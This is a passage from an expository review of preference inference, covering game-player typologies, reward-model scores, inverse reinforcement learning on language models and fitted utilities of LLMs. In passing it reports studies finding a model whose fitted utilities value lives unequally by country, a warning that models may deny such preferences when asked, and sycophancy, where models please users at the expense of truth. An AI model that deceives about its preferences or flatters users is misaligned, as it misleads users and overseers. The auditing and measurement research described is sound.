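The data contain 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants. The games lasted 7 rounds for 1,110 participants, 10 rounds for 362, 20 rounds for 498 and 30 rounds for 968. After each round, participants saw the average contribution of the rest of their group.

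The researchers first grouped people by the shape of their contributions over time. Suppose one player contributes 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and another contributes 10, 10, 10, 10, 0. Both cooperate and then stop, but the ordinary distance between them is 14.1. The first player is closer to someone who contributes 5 in every round, at a distance of 11.2. *Dynamic time warping* corrects this by stretching one sequence to line up with the other, which makes the distance between the first two players zero. It would also have matched the two commuters who left home at 8:00 and 8:15.

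Each person's sequence included her own contributions and the average of the others'. The combined measure of cluster quality peaked at five groups, but the researchers chose six to balance statistical quality and interpretability. The table describes the groups in the 10-round games. The last column shows the average *silhouette score*, which is 1 for people who clearly fit their own group and 0 for people who are equally close to another.

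| Group | Typical behaviour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | Contribute almost nothing throughout | 0.47 |
| Switchers | Alternate between high and low contributions | 0.00 |
| Threshold switchers | Start high, suddenly stop and don't resume | 0.10 |
| Farsighted free riders | Start high and decline, mostly towards the end | 0.05 |
| Unconditional cooperators | Contribute a lot even when others don't | 0.29 |
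| Consistent cooperators | Contribute a lot while others do too | 0.48 |

Hausladen and colleagues inferred rewards only after they had formed the groups. They divided contributions into five levels, used the level of the others' average contribution as the state, and fitted the switching model to each group separately. They allowed two intentions and labelled them cooperative and defecting by comparing them with the rises and falls in people's contributions. Free riders and both kinds of cooperators mostly kept one intention, while Switchers changed intention about half the time.

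To count Switchers across all the games, the researchers set three thresholds. A group's intentions had to be weakly related from one round to the next, switch with a probability above 0.35, and cross the midpoint between the two intentions in more than a quarter of rounds. The researchers applied these thresholds to the averages of 24 groups, six for each game length. Three groups passed, with 628 members, or 21.4 per cent of all participants. This percentage counts everyone in those groups, including any who did not switch often.

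Hausladen and colleagues first found the groups in the contributions, then used the rewards only to interpret them. They acknowledge that similar contributions can have different motives, and they describe fitting the model without the clusters as an important next step.

### When a group is a type of decision-maker

Calling Switchers a type of person implies that switching is a trait of theirs and that they would also switch in another game. A well-fitting model isn't enough to support this, but the study contains some of the relevant evidence.

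To test whether the groups were stable, Hausladen and colleagues repeated the clustering 100 times, each time with a random 80 per cent of people. The new groups closely matched the original ones, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.86. But they also report that people returned to their original group only 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. These results are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm numbered the groups differently in each run, which affects the second figure but not the first.

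Even if the groups are stable, their members needn't be alike. The six groups account for only 29.5 per cent of the variation between people's sequences, and 26.9 per cent of people are closer on average to another group than to their own. Groups can also be stable when the population has no distinct types. For example, an algorithm that splits an evenly spread population into two halves will put the boundary in nearly the same place every time.

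The researchers tested the switching model on people whose data they had not used to fit it. But they had assigned those people to groups using all their contributions, including the ones the model then had to predict. A fairer test would assign people to groups using the first half of a game and predict their contributions in the second half.

Islam, who used EM to group students by inferred rewards, provides better evidence that groups can help. The resulting model predicted students' decisions better than rival methods, including for later students. To show that the rewards caused the improvement, a researcher would also need to compare this model with one that groups students by behaviour and imitates each group directly.

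Each participant appears in only one game, so nobody knows whether a Switcher would switch again in another game. The share of Switchers fell from 41 per cent in 7-round games to 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and zero in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and settle down with experience. If so, switching is a phase many people go through rather than a type of person. The existing data could test this. If many players in the 30-round games look like Switchers in their first ten rounds, the phase explanation is probably right.

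The fall could also be partly an artefact of the measure, because the correlation between one round and the next tends to be underestimated in short records. By a standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.4 would be estimated on average as about 0.03 over 7 rounds and 0.31 over 30. If the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each player, people with the same habits could score below the 0.15 threshold in a short game and above it in a long one.

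An inferred reward function is useful in a typology if it sorts people better than behavioural clusters do, or if it predicts what people do when the rules change. The study can't show better sorting, because behaviour defined its groups, and the alternation that defines Switchers is already visible in the raw contributions. It could test prediction by fitting the model to games with one value of μ and predicting contributions in games with another.

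Hausladen and colleagues argue that the frequent switching is a distinct way of making decisions, not noise. But if someone switches between two intentions with probability one half, her last intention doesn't help predict her next one. The model is then identical to a single policy that picks at random between two ways of acting, which a single reward function can always reproduce. The estimated switching rates for the three groups were 39 to 48 per cent. If switching is equally likely in both directions, the correlation between successive intentions is 1 minus twice the switching rate, or 0.04 to 0.22 here.

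The model's predictions for Switchers are also about what we would expect from chance. In the 10-round games, the average log-probability of their choices was −0.72. If a person chose between two contribution levels by tossing a fair coin, no model could do better than −0.69 on average. Hausladen and colleagues attribute the poor fit for this group to noisy decisions.

The evidence for a second intention is mixed too. Allowing two intentions instead of one improved the log-likelihood on new data by 0.66, but raised the BIC by 75, which counts against the larger model. If the researchers calculated the BIC from an average log-likelihood instead of a total, as the small numbers suggest, its penalty is much too heavy, but the reported BIC still doesn't support a second intention.

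Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience with partners who defect, since many soon cooperate again. This practical advice holds even if Switchers are choosing at random, because it depends only on how often people resume cooperating.

The 7-round games had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while the 10-round games had groups of four. Some of the 20-round games allowed players to punish one another. The falling share of Switchers could reflect these differences as well as the length of the game.

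Players' circumstances also directly affect how they are grouped, because the clustering used other players' contributions. Unconditional and consistent cooperators both contribute a lot, and differ mainly in whether the people around them do the same. A consistent cooperator might have kept contributing in a less generous group, and would then have been classified as unconditional. The researchers can't tell, because she never faced that situation.

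Experimenters can avoid this problem with the *strategy method*, in which they ask each player how much she would contribute at every possible average of the others' contributions. Everyone then faces the same situations, so differences in their answers can't come from the group they happened to join. A meta-analysis that Hausladen and colleagues cite found that 61.3 per cent of people contribute more when others do and 19.2 per cent contribute nothing. However, critics argue that some of the 61.3 per cent may have misunderstood the game. To check whether people stay the same type, researchers could ask them again some months later and see whether their earlier answers predict what they contribute in a real game.

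## Reward scores and utilities in language models

Research on language models, which are programs trained to write text, uses two kinds of numbers that look like preferences. The first are scores that networks called *reward models* give to a language model's responses. These scores describe the judgements of the people who compared responses during training. The second are *fitted utilities*, which describe the choices a language model makes when researchers ask which of two outcomes it prefers.

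### Scores learned from pairwise judgements

To train a reward model, developers show people, called raters, a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. The network learns a score r(x,y) for each response y to a prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the standard method to the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

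This is the softmax rule for two actions with σ = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores.

Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction. If two responses score 3 and 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first 88 per cent of the time, and it predicts the same if they score 13 and 11. We can therefore add any function of the prompt, c(x), to the scores without changing any prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a score has no probabilistic meaning by itself, and recommends an extra calibration step for anyone who needs to know how likely a response is to be right.

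*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the arbitrary constant that can be added to every score by requiring the scores to sum to zero. One such condition is enough when a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. But raters usually compare only responses to the same prompt, which leaves responses to different prompts unlinked, so each prompt needs its own condition.

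Comparing scores across prompts can mislead developers. Suppose they keep only responses that score above 10 as examples of good writing. If two responses to one prompt score 13 and 11, and two responses to another score 3 and 1, they would keep the first pair and discard the second, although the judgements contain no evidence that the first prompt got better answers. A network may well score some topics higher than others because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but this training doesn't test whether those differences are justified.

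This problem doesn't usually affect the training of the language model. The standard objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt raises the average by the same amount whatever the model writes, so the best policy stays the same.

Adding up scores over a conversation is less safe. Suppose a short and a long first reply both score 1, and the best follow-up scores 2 in either case, so both conversations total 3. Adding 5 to every possible follow-up to the long reply changes no predicted judgement but raises that conversation's total to 8. Potential shaping would subtract 5 from the long first reply's score to compensate, but no such correction happens here because raters judged each turn separately. Developers would need judgements of whole conversations to compare them.

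Developers could make scores comparable across prompts by using an anchor, for example by giving every polite refusal a score of zero. But this assumes that refusing is equally good for every prompt, and refusing to explain how to make a bomb is better than refusing to explain how to make soup.

The unit of reward is also a problem when comparing raters or separately trained reward models. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two responses 88 per cent of the time and hurried raters 73 per cent. A model trained on the careful raters' choices will learn a reward gap of 2, and one trained on the hurried raters' choices a gap of 1, even if both groups think the response is better by the same amount. Setting the noise scale to 1 for both Ana and Ben caused the same error.

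### Raters who disagree

Developers usually train one reward model on all raters' judgements. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, and 40 per cent always prefer the detailed one. The model scores the brief answer 0.41 higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the brief answer 60 per cent of the time. A small gap can therefore mean mild preferences or strong preferences that differ between raters.

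The pooled score can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose raters also compare both answers with a rambling one. The 60 per cent who prefer the brief answer rank the three brief, detailed, rambling, and the 40 per cent who prefer the detailed answer rank them detailed, rambling, brief. If nobody makes mistakes and every pair comes up equally often, the brief answer wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, while the detailed one wins 70 per cent because it always beats the rambling one. The Bradley–Terry fit has to match these overall shares. It therefore scores the detailed answer 0.31 higher than the brief one and predicts that 58 per cent of raters will prefer the detailed answer, although 60 per cent prefer the brief one.

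If the developers had left out the rambling answer, the brief one would have the higher score. A pooled reward therefore summarizes votes, and it depends on which responses the developers chose to compare. It isn't the reward function of a typical rater. It also doesn't measure total satisfaction, because a rater with strong preferences counts the same as one with weak preferences who answers just as consistently.

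A mixture model can separate the raters into groups, just as it separated the women by their Saturday records. Suppose one group scores brief answers 2 points higher than detailed ones, the other scores them 2 points lower, and the groups are equally large. A rater who chooses the brief answer in two of three comparisons has a 0.88 probability of belonging to the first group. The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which grouped simulated firefighters and drivers, also uses choices between pairs of options.

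Like potential shaping, adding c(x) to the scores can't change these groups. If developers instead fit a separate reward model to each rater and cluster the raw scores, they should first subtract each rater's average score for each prompt.

High membership probabilities can still be misleading. If someone answers by coin toss and happens to choose the brief answer in six of ten comparisons, the model gives them a 0.98 probability of belonging to the first group, because it has no group for people who answer at random.

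Language models can also supply the judgements. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave models a person's description of what she wanted and asked for numerical judgements of items offered at listed prices. No single utility function measured in dollars fitted the average judgements, even when each item could take whatever value fitted best. A system that treats such numbers as the person's utilities may therefore reach different conclusions from different questions.

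### Recovering a reward model from text

An outsider who wants to know what a language model was trained to do can treat its text as behaviour and apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used a known reward model to train both to write less toxic text. For each model, they then searched for a reward function that scored non-toxic text from the trained version above toxic text from the original version by a clear margin.

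The recovered functions correctly classified 84 per cent of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Both did slightly better than the known reward model, but a perfect copy of that model would have made the same mistakes. The training examples also seem to have come from sentences that people had already labelled as toxic or non-toxic. If so, the method may have learned to recognise toxicity more from the labels than from the language models' behaviour.

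The scores show how little the zero and the unit mean:

| Model | Average score, non-toxic | Average score, toxic | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 11.1 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| 410 million | 7.1 | −18.6 | 25.7 | 2.7 |

The method used by Joselowitz and colleagues learns from differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score would make the toxic scores negative without changing which sentence in a pair scores higher. This weakens the case for treating the positive scores for toxic text as a weakness of the smaller model, as they do. The size of the gap also depends partly on the minimum margin they required, which was 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. The larger model's advantage is more modest in the last column, which is a fairer comparison. When the toxicity training had gone badly, the function recovered for the smaller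 model gave both kinds of text an average score above 400.

A single training run produced eight reward functions that classified text about equally well but gave it different scores. Some seemed to punish toxicity, while others seemed to reward its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because it could reflect the variety of human preferences, but that seems unlikely because all eight functions came from the same data at different points in training. Adding a constant can also turn punishment into reward without changing the difference between scores, as when 0 and −10 become 10 and 0.

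They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the estimated probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2, compared with 6.7 using the original reward. For the larger one, it fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.3, compared with 22.2 using the original. The recovered reward can therefore replace the original for this purpose, though the larger model is a weak test because even the original reward reduced toxic output only slightly.

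*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) reports the ambiguity by using Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. The researcher compares text from the trained model with text from a baseline, checks how wide the distribution is, and then tests whether the inferred reward is useful for training. If the distribution is wide, an auditor should not rely on one function. But too little data can also make it wide, so the auditor should check whether it narrows as more text is added. The distribution also covers only the reward functions and the choice rule that the researcher allowed.

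### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

Researchers can also ask a language model what it prefers, instead of scoring its text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked each model to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

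They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which draws the utility of each outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If μ is 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other, and both have a variance of 1, the model chooses the first 76 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten. Each language model therefore has its own zero and unit, as Ana and Ben did.

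The choices were surprisingly consistent, especially in larger models. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting, and in larger models the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

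Larger models also had more similar utilities. This comparison does not require a shared unit, because it concerns the pattern of each model's utilities and not their size. It can show that two models rank outcomes similarly, but not that one has stronger preferences than the other.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most disturbing results of Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

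U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering," a 2025 paper, calculates how many units of one good have the same utility for a language model as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An exchange rate does not depend on the model's zero or unit, so it avoids the two problems that make raw utilities incomparable. But it magnifies small differences in utility. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a at 0.5 and a difference in b of 1.15, the rate is 10 to 1. If a new wording reduces the difference to 0.35, the rate falls to 2 to 1. That is a shift of only 0.8, in a study where utilities ranged from about −3 to 3. When a model's utilities change little with the number of lives, a is small, so even a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate.

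Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it using seven languages, different phrasings, altered punctuation, other labels for the options, and long passages of code before the question. The utilities were highly correlated across all these variations. This is good evidence for the broad ranking but weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact can stay high while the gaps between similar outcomes change.

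The question is also ambiguous. If one option describes Americans saved from an illness and the other describes Japanese people saved, neither mentions what happens to the people in the other option. A model might choose the better of two pieces of news rather than decide whom to save.

### Changing the question

Forcing a choice has a large effect on the results. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others when it had four possible answers and no neutral one, but when it also had "no preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that for every pair of the 11 countries.

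These results are compatible if the model only slightly prefers some countries. A forced choice turns a slight preference into a consistent ranking, and a neutral answer hides it. But "no preference" could also be a learned response to a sensitive question, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. The neutral answers therefore cast doubt on a rate of ten to one, but they don't show that the model would treat everyone equally when allocating medicine.

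Some order effects may also be a sign of indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose the one labelled A in either order, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured the one labelled B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders, which counts such cases as a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predicted choices much better. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much models would pay for features such as a view. Swapping the options left the estimated weights similar, but GPT-4o's weight on the view became statistically significant. Averaging or swapping is therefore worth the extra queries, especially for weak preferences.

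Other prompt changes that should matter less affect ratings just as much. Khan and colleagues asked five models to rate cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking the models for reasons before the rating shifted the average for that pair by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also changed the ratings for several values.

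In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions and in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings agreed more closely when models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions but not the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could give these answers in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

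Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many of the preferences are weak or depend on context. But they excluded neutral answers from the rankings, and some models gave so many that few comparisons remained, so the fall does not show that the models contradict themselves.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on which preferences stay stable across contexts. It collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The ranking of 50 outcomes from different domains stayed mostly stable, but rankings within more subjective categories changed more, and exchange rates changed by large factors. We would expect this from the formula for exchange rates. It is reasonable to report that a model ranks preventing a disaster above receiving a kayak, but a claim about how many lives it would trade for another needs to include the wording, answer format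 and context.

A single ranking may not capture a model's preferences, even in a fixed context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked models to choose between jokes or between people in moral dilemmas, varying the wording and whether the model was given a role to play. If several hidden rankings predict the choices better than one, according to its title, then a single fitted utility pools those rankings, much as a reward model pools the judgments of raters who disagree.

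*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check whether such preferences hold beyond one-off questions. It infers a model's preferences from 15 one-off choice tasks, such as lists of paired options, and again from repeated strategic games. Both estimates use the same utility function and allow for decision-making errors, so researchers can compare them directly. If the two disagreed, utilities fitted to one-off questions would poorly predict how a model plays the repeated games.

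### Do preferred outcomes change a model's work?

A stable ranking might still affect nothing except the answers to such questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the elicitation for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88 per cent, so these models' choices were orderly too, like those of the models in the 2025 study.

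They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each entry. The table also includes three comparisons used to check whether the prompt could affect quality at all.

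| Comparison | Share of decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. The judges could detect better work, and the models did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they responded to at least some stated consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate the model.

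This conclusion is only about whether preferences motivate better work, and preferences could matter in other ways. A person may sincerely prefer one charity to another and write an equally good essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work.

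### Trade-offs in polite speech

Researchers can also start from a theory of what a speaker is trying to achieve. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that psychologists had developed for polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose between eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". The probability of choosing description u when the cake deserves s stars is proportional to

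exp(α [w₁ U(informing) + w₂ U(kindness) + w₃ U(impression)])

The first utility is high if the listener can work out the true rating, and the second is high if the description suggests a high rating. The third is high if the description gives the listener the intended impression of how the speaker balances honesty and kindness. The number φ describes that intended impression, from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative). The researchers estimated φ, the three weights and α from each model's answers.

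α is the inverse of the noise scale. The model estimates α separately from the weights, so less consistent choices by a speaker need not lead to lower estimated weights on every goal. The weights describe how a speaker trades one goal for another, much as the value of time describes how commuters trade money for time.

The weights still depend on the units of the utilities. The kindness utility is the number of stars that the description suggests, so if each star counted double, half the weight would produce the same choices. This affects the comparison with people, whose weights came from an earlier experiment with a scale of zero to three hearts, so a language model that made the same trade-offs as people might still get different weights.

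Telling models to be informative or kind moved their estimates in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions moved people's. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that did not. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the two versions from Google and OpenAI were different models.

When told to make the listener feel good, the models had a low φ, a high weight on impression, and low weights on informing and kindness. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. They suggest testing the measure on models trained to be sycophantic, which would show whether it can detect sycophancy that the prompt didn't ask for.

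The fitted model's average squared error on held-out answers was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. The estimates therefore contain information about the language models' choices, but random parameters are a weak baseline. Comparing the fitted model with one that has only one or two goals would show whether all three are necessary.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training two base models, Qwen and Llama, on human or synthetic feedback, using two datasets and two algorithms. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the algorithm. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing than Llama throughout. They note that Brian Christian and colleagues similarly found that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. Two reward models trained on identical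 judgements could therefore disagree about which response is better, as well as about what scores to give.
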